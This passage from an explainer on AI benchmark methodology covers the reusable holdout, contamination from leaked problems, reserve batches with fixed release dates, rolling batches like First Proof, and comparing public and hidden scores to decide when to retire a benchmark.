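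The reusable holdout, a method that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in the same year, is especially well suited to a benchmark with public and hidden splits. The keeper privately compares the scores on the two splits. If they differ by less than a threshold, the keeper reports only the public score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the hidden problems. If they differ by more, the keeper reports the hidden score with random noise added. Only these noisy reports use up the hidden split appreciably, so the keeper can reuse it for a very large number of tests as long as most of them show no gap.

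For most benchmarks, repeated scoring is probably a smaller danger than the problems leaking into training data, which neither method prevents. Kaggle's contests showed little inflation despite thousands of entries, whereas a single leak from a developer's logs is enough to contaminate the benchmark.

### Reserves and release dates

Since a hidden split will eventually leak or become too easy, its makers can plan for its replacement. Suppose they collect 3,000 problems, check them all for errors, and then divide them at random into three batches of 1,000. They publish the first batch and use the second as the hidden split for two years. They then publish the second and switch to the third, which they have kept in reserve. The batches are comparable because they differ only by chance, and each is large enough to detect a 5-point gap. The 3,000 problems would cost about $450,000 at GSM1k's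 price per problem and about $1.4 million at Soohak's.

A fixed release date also makes it possible to test for contamination. Models trained before that date cannot have learned the batch from the published files, so their scores on the batch and the reserve show how the two compare in difficulty. If later models do better on the published batch than on the reserve, and by a wider margin than the earlier models did, exposure is a likely reason. Once the batch is public, outsiders can also look for errors that the keeper missed. Son and colleagues planned to publish Soohak in late 2026, after the government competition they had built it for, and to test models on request until then.

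Problems held in reserve can become obsolete before anyone uses them, as GSM1k nearly did. First Proof avoids this by collecting a new batch every few months and publishing everything, including the systems' logs, once it has graded the solutions. It planned a third batch for August to October 2026. But a change in scores between batches is weak evidence for or against contamination, because the batches are not random parts of one pool. The second allowed longer proofs than the first, used newer models to screen out easy problems and had formal grading.

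Haimes and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers routinely compare public and hidden scores and retire the benchmark once they measure significant inflation. The makers would have to correct for the number of models tested, or a false alarm would soon lead them to retire a good benchmark. In 2024, Haimes and colleagues noted that these comparisons would be a heavy burden because no platform existed to run them easily. NIST's new testing service could do some of the work if developers agree to use it.
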